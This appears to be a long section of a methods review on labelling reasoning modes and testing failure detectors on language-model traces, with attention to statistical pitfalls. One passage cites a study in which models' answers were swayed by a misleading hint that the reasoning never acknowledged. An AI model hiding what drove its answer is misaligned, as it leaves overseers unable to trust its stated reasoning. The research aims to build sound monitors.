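Judges do well when they give one label to a whole trace. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a judge decided whether a model mainly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. The judge's kappa was 0.94 with each of two human labellers, whose kappa with each other was 0.96. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports agreement of 0.71 on whether a trace contained any backtracking, but low agreement on how many times it happened.

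Dividing a track into modes requires labels for individual steps, and these are harder to get right. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared a model judge's labels with one person's on 56 steps of agents' work. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.43 for retrieving information, 0.22 for planning, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.11 for grounding. The judge marked planning in 22 steps and the human in 11. The sample is small, and the categories may have been unusually vague. Using several judges, as Gjølbye and colleagues did, may not solve the problem, because models can agree by making the same mistakes.

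One such mistake would be to rely on stock phrases. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), three judges sorted reasoning steps into reflection, backtracking and other. Each judge agreed with a simple keyword search on more than 85 percent of steps. The search counted phrases such as "Alternatively" and "another approach" as backtracking. Some of the agreement must come from steps that were obviously neither reflection nor backtracking, but the result suggests that a judge may add little to the search.

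Tool calls and edited files are closer to a feeding buzz. A log can show that the model ran its tests at one step and rewrote a different function at the next, and file changes can also reveal attempted shortcuts in code. The model writes the commands, but the test results come from outside it. As with the gannets' dives, the absence of a tool call is less informative, because a model may change its plan several times between two calls, and a long proof may involve no tools at all.

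Forcing an answer at intermediate points shows what the model would conclude if it had to stop there. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers, a probe and a judge on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On exam questions that mostly test recall, forced answers and the probe predicted the final answer long before the judge could find it in the text. On harder science questions, all three improved at a similar rate. A judge may therefore place a decision much later than it occurred, at least on easy questions.

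Boppana and colleagues also checked whether remarks such as "wait" coincide with changes in the answer the probe predicts. Backtracking, realisations and reconsiderations were more than twice as frequent in traces where the probe was not confident throughout than in traces where it was (0.045 against 0.020 per step). The timing of these remarks relative to shifts in the prediction was much less consistent. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift as elsewhere on the recall questions, but not on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the remarks seemed to come before the shifts, and the results changed substantially with the size of the window.

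Forced answers don't show which method a model is using, and interrupting the model may produce a guess it had not settled on. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), answers forced before any reasoning matched the model's usual answer on 67 percent of forecasting questions, and they were spread over several candidates.

Interventions on the activations test whether a state influences behaviour. If pushing the activation vectors towards a state named "checking" makes the model check its work more often, the name becomes much more credible. Leckie and colleagues' experiment with lists of animals passed such a test, but for a probe's direction rather than a fitted state. Gjølbye and colleagues pushed activations along the direction that predicts a problem's difficulty, and the shape of the track did not change in proportion to the push. Harrasse and colleagues' state-swap test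 altered the fitted model rather than the language model, so it is not an intervention in this sense. Interventions still require labels, because someone has to decide whether the model checked its work.

### Why labels from the text are only partly independent

A caribou's camera and GPS receiver make separate errors, but a reasoning trace and its track share errors because each helps to produce the other. For example, a judge might label every sentence that begins with "Wait" as a change of strategy, while the track always jumps at that word because the word has a distinctive vector. The labels and the track would then agree perfectly even if the model never changed its method.

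Two checks would help separate the effect of a sentence's opening word from the effect of the behaviour. The first compares only sentences with the same opening, to test whether the track differs between a "Wait" that leads to a new method and one that doesn't. The second computes the same descriptors from the track of an unrelated language model as it reads the finished trace. If the second model's descriptors predict the labels just as well, the original descriptors reflect the text and not the reasoning of the model that wrote it.

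Labels from text can also miss what a track might reveal. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a misleading hint influenced a model's answer. In 11.8 percent of them, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. If a judge labeled those cases from the text, each correct detection of the hint's influence would count as a false alarm.

### Clusters named from content and position

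In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) named their states by looking at them, a common shortcut. They had three small models answer questions in numbered steps. For each step, they reduced the token vectors to 128 entries, put them in a matrix X with one row per token, and computed the Gram matrix XᵀX, which records how the entries vary together. They summed these matrices from the first step through the current one and kept the 64 largest eigenvalues, which measure how much the vectors extend in their main directions. They then sorted the steps into five clusters using k-means, which groups nearby points.

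The researchers read the steps in each cluster, summarised what they had in common and noted how early they came in the reasoning. For a Llama model answering questions about social situations, they named the clusters scenario description, problem framing, option analysis, detailed option evaluation and answer synthesis. They treat the match between these roles and the clusters' average positions as support for the names.

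But the method builds position into the clusters. Adding another XᵀX can never make an eigenvalue smaller, so the numbers for a step grow with the amount of text before it. The clusters should then mostly divide traces into early, middle and late steps, whatever the model is doing. Their average positions, sorted from earliest to latest, fit this explanation very well:

| Questions, Llama model | Earliest cluster | Second | Third | Fourth | Latest cluster |
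|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | 1.16 | 1.58 | 2.14 | 3.09 | 6.47 |
| Common sense | 1.18 | 1.65 | 2.07 | 3.06 | 6.46 |
| School maths | 1.17 | 1.56 | 2.06 | 3.15 | 6.50 |

It would be surprising if interpreting a social situation and solving a sum had phases at the same positions to within a tenth of a step. The phase names are also doubtful, because "scenario description" comes fourth, "detailed option evaluation" is described as drawing a conclusion, and "answer synthesis" is described as comparing options with the context.

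Yu and colleagues also simulated traces from the probabilities of moving between clusters, and the clusters usually appeared in the right order. This is expected because they estimated the probabilities from traces that already had this order.

The naming shows that steps in a cluster tend to come at similar points, and early steps often set up a problem while late ones conclude. The activations may therefore reveal nothing about a step's role beyond what its number does. A simple test is to sort the steps into five groups by number alone, mix these groups with the real clusters, and see whether readers who don't know which is which find the real clusters more coherent.

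### A labelling procedure

1. **Define the modes before fitting anything.** The definitions should cover the difficult boundaries, such as where correcting a slip becomes changing strategy. In *BiasTrace* (2026), two people labelled 12 traces, refined their guidelines where they disagreed, and then independently labelled 100 more.

2. **Label blind.** The labellers should see the text and tool logs but not the fitted states or any plot of the track. The researcher should decide which state corresponds to which mode on one half of the problems and test that choice on the other half. With five states and three modes there are 243 possible assignments, and the best of them will look good partly by chance.

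3. **Measure agreement between labellers.** Kappa should be reported for each mode and at the level of steps. *BiasTrace* dropped two labels on which the judge's kappa with humans was below 0.3, and one of them was "unresolved", which is uncomfortably close to giving up. If people can't agree on when a mode occurs, their labels can't show that a fitted state has found it.

4. **Report a confusion matrix.** This table counts how often each labelled mode falls in each fitted state. In an invented example with 1,000 sentences, the states are named after the modes they match best:

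| Labelled mode | "Calculating" state | "Exploring" state | "Checking" state | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating (700) | 600 | 60 | 40 | 86% |
| Exploring (200) | 70 | 110 | 20 | 55% |
| Checking (100) | 60 | 10 | 30 | 30% |

Overall, 74 percent of the labels match, compared with 70 percent if every sentence were labeled "calculating." The model identifies less than a third of the checking sentences, and only 30 of the 90 sentences it labels as checking actually are.

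5. **Allow a tolerance in steps, and correct for it.** Labellers may place a change of strategy at the sentence that announces it, while the track changes a sentence or two earlier or later. A detected change can therefore count as correct if it falls within a few sentences of a labelled one, as long as each detection matches only one label. The tolerance makes guessing easier too. If a detector marks ten of a trace's 100 sentences at random, it has a 10 percent chance of hitting a given change exactly. The chance rises to 53 percent with a tolerance of three sentences on either side, and to 92 percent with ten. Results should therefore cover several tolerances, each next to the score for the same number of randomly placed marks.

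## Testing a detector so that recognising the problem cannot help

Hard problems produce more failed attempts than easy ones, as well as longer traces and different activation vectors. A detector that recognises hard problems will therefore score most failed attempts above most successful ones, even if it can't distinguish failing from successful attempts at the same problem. This can also happen with shape descriptors, since directness in Gjølbye and colleagues' 7B model varied mostly between problems.

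Recognising that a problem is difficult is useful for tasks such as deciding how much computation to allocate to it. But a monitor has to assess a particular attempt at the problem, which the model has already begun.

### Pairs from the same problem

AUROC here compares every failed attempt with every successful one, and a tie earns half credit. In some of these pairs both attempts are at the same problem, and in the rest they are at different problems. If λ is the share of same-problem pairs, then

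pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that the same model attempted ten times each. The model solved the easy task nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a score depends only on the task, assigning a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one.

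| Failed attempt | Successful attempt | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90. Within tasks it is 9/18, or 0.5, because all attempts at one task have the same score. Here λ is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and it is zero when there is only one attempt per task. In the benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, fewer than 0.07 percent of pairs came from the same model working on the same task.

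A detector that recognised failing attempts would also do well on pairs from different problems, so a high pooled AUROC is compatible with that ability, but it isn't evidence for it. Jiang and colleagues, like Furuya and Tanimura, report one AUROC for each set of questions, so their results don't show how much of TRACED's or StALT's performance comes from recognising hard questions.

A researcher can test whether a detector does more than recognise the problem in two ways. With one attempt per problem, they can build the best possible prediction from the question alone and measure how much the track adds. With many attempts per problem, they can compute the within-problem AUROC directly.

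### Early signals against a difficulty baseline

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, used both. Bulut first tested whether the first 512 tokens of an attempt help predict its outcome. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted 89 problems of intermediate difficulty from the MATH benchmark. The baseline used only information available before the model wrote anything: a human difficulty rating, the topic, five simple counts from the problem text, and which model was answering. Bulut then added fifteen features summarising the early tokens, including entropy, changes in the output probabilities and the geometry of the activation vectors. Bulut pre-registered the features, the method and the criterion for success, fixing them before seeing the results, and used the 17 test problems for a single evaluation.

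The early signals raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with a 95 percent interval from −0.054 to +0.167. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.78 for a second outcome, whether fresh attempts limited to 4,096 tokens usually succeed. Neither change was statistically significant.

This is only weak evidence that the geometric measurements don't help. The main test had 33 attempts, and its interval includes gains large enough to be useful. Removing the human difficulty rating from the baseline raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91, which suggests how noisy such a small test is. The measurements also covered only the size of the activation vectors, the relative step length and the angle between successive vectors. They left out turning angles between steps, directness and curvature, so the test provides little evidence about the shape of the trajectory.

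Bulut's analyses of public data are more persuasive. One used 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. Bulut scored each solution by the success rate of the other solutions to the same problem, without reading the solution being scored. Most problems had only one other solution. This score reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for published probes. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each, the same method reached 0.917.

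(Leaving out an attempt's own result has an odd side effect. If nine of ten attempts succeed, each success gets a score of 8/9 and the failure gets 9/9, so the score ranks every pair within a problem wrongly. The right reference for "no information about the attempt" is still 0.5.)

### A probe that worked only between problems

In the most direct test, Bulut reconstructed a result by Joey David, who had reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe on the first few tokens of reasoning. Bulut took a public collection of 256 solutions to each of 128 maths problems, written by a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and ran the texts back through the model to recover the activations. A probe on the first four tokens reached an AUROC of 0.849 when Bulut pooled the problems. When Bulut compared solutions only within the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the probe's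 AUROC was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527.

| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

Even the pooled score almost disappears within 32 tokens. It seems that the first activation vectors still carry a lot of information about the prompt, and this information fades from the latest vector as the model writes.

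One objection is that a probe trained on pooled data learns the differences between problems, which are easiest to learn, and misses a subtler signal within each problem. Bulut checked this afterwards by subtracting each problem's average vector before training. The within-problem AUROC was 0.49 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32 (interval 0.522 to 0.588), and 0.52 to 0.54 after that, so there is a small signal.

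Separate probes for each problem found most of the signal in three of the 22 problems, where the AUROC after four tokens was 0.78 to 0.92. These three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning first. Answering directly and reasoning first are different modes, and the difference was detectable from the first tokens, though a reader of the text would probably notice it soon too.

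### Restarts as a control for breakthroughs

Claims about turning points inside a trace need a different control. A common test is to cut a trace at several points, have the model continue from each, and look for the point where the continuations start to succeed. A sudden rise in the success rate may be due to the token limit rather than a breakthrough, because a later cut leaves less of the solution to write, and the remainder may only then fit within the limit.

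Bulut cut traces at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and ran four continuations from each, with 1,024 tokens for further reasoning. As a control, the same models started from scratch with limits of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. A partial trace counted as having value that fresh computation could not buy if it met three conditions:

- At least three of the four continuations succeeded, and the next cut confirmed this.
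- Their success rate was at least 50 percentage points above that of fresh attempts with the same total number of tokens.
- Fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens did not reach the 75 percent threshold either.

Only 1 of the 178 combinations of problem and model qualified. That is rare even if we count only the 51 where a turning point could plausibly have appeared, leaving out the 84 that Bulut classed as unsolved and the 43 classed as solvable almost from the first token.

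In all nine cases where Bulut could match the token totals exactly, continuing a partial trace beat restarting, by a median of 31 percentage points. But with a larger limit, fresh attempts usually reached the same threshold, so the earlier reasoning had mostly saved tokens. The abrupt falls in entropy that Xu and colleagues describe may therefore be real change points and still mark states that the model could have reached from scratch with the same total number of tokens.

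Bulut ran the restart experiment and the tests of early signals only on small models in compressed 4-bit form, and only with mathematics problems. A large reasoning model might have more genuine turning points, but nobody has yet run the same experiment on one.

### Evidence for a signal within problems

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found a stronger within-problem signal in a 2.6B model that passes each token through the same layers four times. The model had to decide whether a statement followed from a few logical facts and rules. Kirin trained a probe on the activation vectors for the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and tested it only on attempts that had not yet stated an answer.

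On a first set of questions, the probe scored 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the tokens the model had chosen. Most of that lead disappeared on a second set of 1,164 questions, where the baseline also used features of the question such as the length of the proof. This baseline scored 0.681, and adding the activation vectors raised the score by 0.053 (interval −0.006 to +0.109). Whether the interval included zero depended on how the software broke ties when it divided the data, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random orders.

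The result was clearer for pairs of attempts at the same problem. The probe gave the correct attempt the better score in 74 percent of 73 pairs (interval 64 to 83 percent). But a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens got 75 percent, so the activation vectors had no advantage over the text.

Kirin also found that the probe was probably detecting when the model was about to answer too soon. In 78 percent of all 237 mixed pairs, the wrong attempt committed to an answer earlier than the correct one. The probe was right in 76 percent of those pairs and in 52 percent of the others. This gives some support to the idea that modes can be detected, but not to the idea that detecting them requires activations. The result may also be specific to the task or model, since the probe was right in only 53 percent of pairs on school maths and 57 percent with a closely related model,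 and both intervals include chance.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the bolder claim that models detect errors internally without showing this in their text. In Qwen2.5 3B, a probe on the activation vector from the first reasoning step predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.787. A word-frequency classifier on the text of that step scored 0.590.

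The gap of 0.20 has less interesting explanations. The activation vector also reflects the problem, which the text classifier apparently did not see. Word frequencies also represent the text crudely. On Kirin's first set, a similar classifier scored 0.641 and a fine-tuned language model given the same tokens scored 0.770, although the language model's score fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled attempts by their first answer instead of their last.

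Yuan and colleagues checked for the effect of difficulty using five attempts at each of 50 problems. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both correct and wrong attempts. In four ordinary models, wrong attempts got higher average error scores than correct ones, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations (their text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83, which doesn't match their table). If the scores are roughly normal, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69. In the one reasoning model, with 14 such problems, the difference went the other way and was not significant. The check also used probes on whole traces, so it doesn't support the claim about the first step.

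They then tried four ways of using the signal to improve answers, and none of them worked well:

- Pushing activations away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest push lowered it by 6 in the smaller model.
- Having the model retry every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points.
- Blending in activation vectors from a correct attempt, in equal parts, cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65 percent to zero.
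- Picking the best of 12 attempts by probe score gave 62 percent accuracy in the 3B model, against 56 percent for a random pick and 75 percent for a majority vote. In the 7B model it gave 70 percent, against 72 percent for a random pick.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. The blending experiment doesn't add much, because vectors from one attempt don't fit the text of another, and forcing them in could break the model whether or not the signal is causal. The last experiment is more informative than they acknowledge. Choosing among attempts at the same problem is effectively a within-problem test, and the probe did little better than chance. So it's doubtful that the signal is very diagnostic for a single attempt.

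Information about the attempt itself seems to grow as the attempt goes on. In coding runs by three Llama models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a within-task AUROC of 0.51 after one turn and 0.60 after ten. The AUROC was lower for the strongest model than for the weakest. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found a similar pattern in measures of next-token certainty, including entropy. Information about a question's difficulty appears early, while the weaker information about whether a particular answer is right is concentrated near the end.

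A real signal may still be too weak to act on. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' simulations on one benchmark, stopping unpromising runs after five turns solved more tasks within a fixed budget only if the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

### Successive fixes are not independent animals

Ecologists call a version of this mistake pseudoreplication. If ten tagged caribou yield 5,000 recorded positions each, the sample for a question about caribou is ten animals, not 50,000 positions. Aebischer, Robertson and Kenward (1993), in *Compositional analysis of habitat use from animal radio-tracking data*, recommended basing analysis on the individual animal. *Autocorrelation of location estimates and the analysis of radiotracking data* (1999) likewise advises against methods that use locations as the sample unit.

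The same mistake can inflate the score of a trained classifier. *Challenges of machine learning model validation using correlated behaviour data* (Ferdinandy, Gerencsér and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers trained to recognise eight behaviours, such as trotting and eating, from motion sensors on 21 dogs and 7 wolves. Accuracy looked much higher when the recordings were divided at random than when one animal was held out at a time, because a random division puts neighbouring moments from the same animal into both the training and the test data. Random splits are still common. *Practical guidelines for validation of supervised machine learning models* (Wilson, Schoeman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 119 studies of this kind, of which 56 used only random splits and 23 split by individual.

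For a language model, the problem takes the place of the animal, but holding out whole problems is not enough. Every dog sits, trots and eats, so recognising the dog does not reveal what it is doing. Many problems, however, produce only failures or only successes, so recognising the problem reveals the outcome. Splitting by problem stops a detector from memorising particular problems, but it can still learn what hard problems look like and recognise new ones. Only comparisons between attempts at the same problem stop it from using difficulty to predict the outcome.

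Grouping problems by difficulty is a partial substitute. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared a probe with a judge model on maths problems at five difficulty levels, for each of three models. The probe had the higher AUROC in all 15 groups, by 0.02 to 0.19, so it is unlikely to outperform the judge only on easy problems. But two problems with the same rating can differ in how hard they are for a given model.

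### The comparisons to run

The test first requires enough attempts at each problem to see both success and failure, because problems without both outcomes contribute nothing to the within-problem AUROC. If a model solves a problem with probability q, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r attempts is 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. With q = 0.9, this is 34 percent for four attempts and 88 percent for twenty. All attempts at a problem should go into the same training, tuning or test set.

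A researcher also has to choose when to score an attempt. The quarter mark depends on the attempt's final length, which a live monitor doesn't know, so scoring there can leak that length to the detector. Scoring after a fixed number of tokens or turns avoids this leak. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published detector whose AUROC was 0.63 at the quarter mark and 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

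Within-problem scores remove difficulty, but they don't show whether the shape of the track was needed. That takes baselines, computed on the same attempts and at the same point:

| Baseline | What it uses | What it means if shape adds nothing to it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Problem text, difficulty rating, or the activation vector before the first token | The detector recognises hard problems |
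| Length | Tokens or steps so far | Counting would do as well |
| Entropy | Next-token probabilities | The model's uncertainty about its next words is enough |
| Text | A fine-tuned language model reading the same tokens | The transcript is enough |
| Location probe | The activation vectors themselves | The position of the track is enough |

The question baseline matters only for pooled scores, because it is constant within a problem. Length still matters after a length correction, because the correction may not remove all of its effect. The location probe is the most important baseline for testing a claim about geometry, and also the hardest for a shape descriptor to beat.

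These baselines can perform nearly as well as probes. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used hidden-state probes to predict wrong answers by two Qwen3 models with an AUROC of 0.81, while eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, gave 0.77 to 0.78. The difference was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 margin they had set in advance. They also tried to find the step after which an attempt could no longer recover. In all ten runs on the 4B model, a probe trained to do this failed to beat a rule that always picks a step at the same fraction of the trace's length. A detector of mode changes needs that kind of baseline too, since some changes tend to come late.

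The fairest comparison is to fit the baseline with and without the descriptors and report the difference. The result can depend on how the features are combined. Kirin at first compressed 24,576 activation values together with a handful of simpler features, which left the simpler features with 0.011 percent of the weight, so the "combined" probe was effectively the activation probe. Compressing only the activations and adding the other features afterwards solved this.

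Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole problems, not individual attempts. Suppose there are 50 attempts at each of 20 problems, and results for the same problem have a correlation of 0.5. For a simple average such as accuracy, these 1,000 attempts carry as much information as about 39 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5)). An interval that treats all 1,000 as independent would be about five times too narrow.

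Finally, some problems have to stay untouched until every choice, including the layer, stride, window, length correction and threshold, is final. Wilson and colleagues describe such data as held in a "vault". Trajectory analysis needs a vault more than most methods do because it involves so many choices. If a researcher tries 40 independent versions of a useless detector, each with a standard error of 0.03, the best will have an AUROC of about 0.56 on average. That is as high as the best within-problem score Bulut found with a probe that had to work across problems.

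## Detecting changes of strategy and giving up

After writing "Wait", a model may redo the same sum, correct a slip, or adopt a different method. Only the last is a change of strategy. A workable definition is that a reader can name one method before the change and a different one after it, whether or not a word such as "Wait" marks it.

Giving up covers four cases that need separate definitions.

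| Case | What happens | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a promising approach too early | The model leaves a method that would have worked | The old method, continued from that point, reaches the right answer |
| Conceding | The model writes that it cannot solve the task | The same model solves the task in other attempts |
| Guessing | The model gives an answer its reasoning doesn't support | Continuations from the same point give different answers |
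| Writing on without progress | The text grows but the solution gets no closer | Forced answers stop improving |

In ecology, giving-up time is the time between an animal's last find in a patch and its departure. A language model can give up and keep writing about the same thing, so there may be no equivalent departure to detect.

### Strategy shifts and the shape of the track

Gjølbye and colleagues had three fairly small models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) label the sentences in programming traces, and kept the majority label. The categories included strategy shifting, voicing doubt, self-correction and verification. Agreement on single sentences was good (a kappa of 0.72), but the disagreements were mostly about whether a sentence corrected an error or changed the strategy, which is the distinction that matters most here.

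The researchers then calculated how much of the association between a problem's difficulty and its length-corrected directness each behaviour could account for statistically.

| Model | Strategy shifting | Voicing doubt | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82% | 98% | −24% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71% | 91% | −32% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 145% | 141% | −7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 135% | 127% | −9% |
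| QwQ-32B | 28% | 12% | −27% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 30% | −6% | 85% |

For strategy shifting and doubt, the confidence intervals exclude zero in all four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In Phi-4-Reasoning, verification is the strongest correlate instead. A behaviour's share of the association can exceed 100 percent when the rest of the association has the opposite sign. Shares of 82 and 98 percent in one model cannot be separate contributions, so the two behaviours must largely rise and fall together across problems.

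These rates are for whole problems, so they cannot show that anything happened to the track at the shifts, and the association with difficulty was already present in the first tenth of each trace. If harder problems contain more shifts for their length, these positive shares also mean that problems with more shifts have straighter tracks, whereas we would expect less straight tracks if each shift were a turn.

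Gjølbye and colleagues also report one test within traces. They cut each trace into 100-token windows and compared the directness of windows with many strategy shifts and windows with few. The difference was statistically significant in five of seven models, but small. If the test used all of a model's roughly 2,500 traces, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations would be significant. Each window also holds only about ten recorded positions, and they describe no control for sentence length or for words like "Wait" in this test. The result is weak evidence that shape differs near a strategy shift, and it doesn't show that shifts can be detected from shape.

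A detector may also fail to transfer between models. The researchers used activation vectors from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to derive a direction for strategy shifting, then mapped it into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The mapped direction had a correlation of only 0.03 with how often the second model changed strategy.

### How often models change strategy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched more than a million traces for changes of strategy. Most came from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models that they had trained with reinforcement learning, on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour. A trace counted as shifted only if it contained a cue such as "wait" or "this fails because" and a judge model, GPT-4o, also found a material revision, such as a new method or a rejected hypothesis. Doubtful cases counted as unshifted.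 By this rule, 6.31 percent of traces contained a shift.

The true rate could be considerably higher, because the rule excludes every shift that comes without a cue. The researchers had people read 100 maths responses without cue words, and they found no shifts, but the rate in such responses could still be as high as about 3 percent. The researchers found a rate of 2.65 percent in mathematics with their smallest model, so they could have missed as many shifts as they found. They also cut each trace to 4,096 characters, roughly 1,000 tokens, which would remove most of a long reasoning trace. Their figures for DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics are inconsistent, with 4.96 percent in one table and at most 0.25 percent in the text.

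Shifted traces were much less accurate. For the smallest model, accuracy was 2.57 percent with a shift and 16.44 percent without one. That difference is mostly an artefact of pooling tasks, because about 83 percent of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4 percent with a shift and 32.7 percent without one. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the mathematics gap from 18 percentage points to 8, so more than half of it seems to come from the model changing strategy more often on problems it tends to fail.

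The remaining 8 points suggest that a shift predicts failure to some extent even when difficulty is held constant, but they don't show that shifting causes failure. A model may be more likely to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly. The maths prompt also set a limit of 750 tokens, so a model that started again halfway could run out of tokens. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted the model to reconsider and answer again, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32 to 41 percent. A detector of strategy changes would therefore be a poor substitute for a detector of failure, and a monitor that stopped every attempt at its first shift would stop some that would have succeeded.

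### Phrases and entropy spikes

A trace's average entropy doesn't reliably indicate whether it contains a shift. In the same study, higher entropy went with fewer shifts in mathematics and more in crosswords. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for local spikes in entropy instead. It splits a trace at blank lines and marks a switch wherever the next passage begins with one of nine phrases, such as "alternatively" or "another approach". It also marks a switch where next-token entropy is above a threshold both at the end of one passage and at the start of the next. This second rule can find changes that lack a stock phrase, as when a model stuck on a geometric argument moved to coordinates with the words "Let me think about the coordinates".

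To set the threshold, they took 60 responses per model and chose the lowest value at which at least 80 percent of the detected boundaries were real switches. People judged the clear cases, and a language model judged the ambiguous ones. The 80 percent requirement limits false alarms but doesn't measure how many real switches the method misses. The chosen thresholds ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 across four models, so a threshold tuned on one model may not suit another, even though entropy has the same unit in every model.

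By this method, the models switched about 12 to 14 times per response, whereas d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found any shift in only a few percent of traces. Peng and colleagues used olympiad-level problems and much longer traces, but they also defined a switch differently. They print a trace divided into 11 "thoughts", and several of these begin by checking an earlier calculation, which is a change of activity but not of method.

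Peng and colleagues used the boundaries to try to reduce what they call under-thinking, the first kind of giving up. For each passage between two switches, they gave the model the question and that passage, suppressed words such as "wait" and "but", and let it continue to an answer. If the answer was right, they counted the passage as promising and trained the model to prefer that continuation to its original switch. This comes close to directly testing whether the model abandoned an approach that would have worked, but the model might also have solved the problem from scratch. Bulut's restart experiment was designed to control for that possibility.

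The training cut the average number of tokens by 19 to 35 percent in four models and raised average accuracy by 2 to 4 points. An ablation compared training data built from both signals with data built from each signal alone. The table gives accuracy and tokens per response.

| Signals used to find switches | Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3 8B, AIME 2024 | R1-Distill 1.5B, MATH-500 | R1-Distill 1.5B, AIME 2024 |
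|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 91.4%, 4,724 | 62.1%, 10,895 | 82.0%, 4,385 | 27.5%, 11,273 |
| Phrases and entropy | 93.4%, 2,139 | 64.6%, 7,640 | 83.6%, 2,691 | 30.8%, 7,577 |
| Entropy only | 93.4%, 3,528 | 63.3%, 9,712 | 82.2%, 2,609 | 29.2%, 8,316 |
| Phrases only | 93.0%, 3,642 | 62.9%, 9,685 | 83.4%, 3,554 | 28.7%, 8,199 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the signals are complementary. The clearest support is the drop to 2,139 tokens for Qwen3 8B, but that drop seems to depend on the entropy threshold. With both signals and a threshold of 1.0 or 1.6 instead of 1.3, the same model used 3,458 or 3,548 tokens, hardly fewer than with one signal. The ablation also measures only how useful the boundaries are for training, and they could be useful even if many were in the wrong place.

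### Answers that change before any text appears

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5B-parameter model that reasons without writing. It passes its activation vectors through the same block of layers repeatedly, and its designers trained it to produce an answer after any number of passes. This let Cui and Ye record the probability of each answer option after each of 30 passes. They used 260 four-option multiple-choice questions, each in 25 different orders.

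They counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes, another later led for at least three, and the model ended on the second. This happened in 32 percent of cases. In 52 percent of these, the model moved to the correct answer. A random move from a wrong option to one of the other three would be correct a third of the time. The abandoned option was usually the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. For "What are starfish classified as?", the model first favoured "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm".

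Cui and Ye call backtracking beneficial because accuracy was 34 percent higher in cases with it than without it. That comparison mixes different questions, and some may lead to a wrong first impression that is easy to correct. Because they ran every question 25 times, they could compare runs with and without backtracking on the same question. It would also help to know how often the model abandoned a correct answer. The breakdown of abandoned options lists only wrong ones, and these add up to 100 percent.

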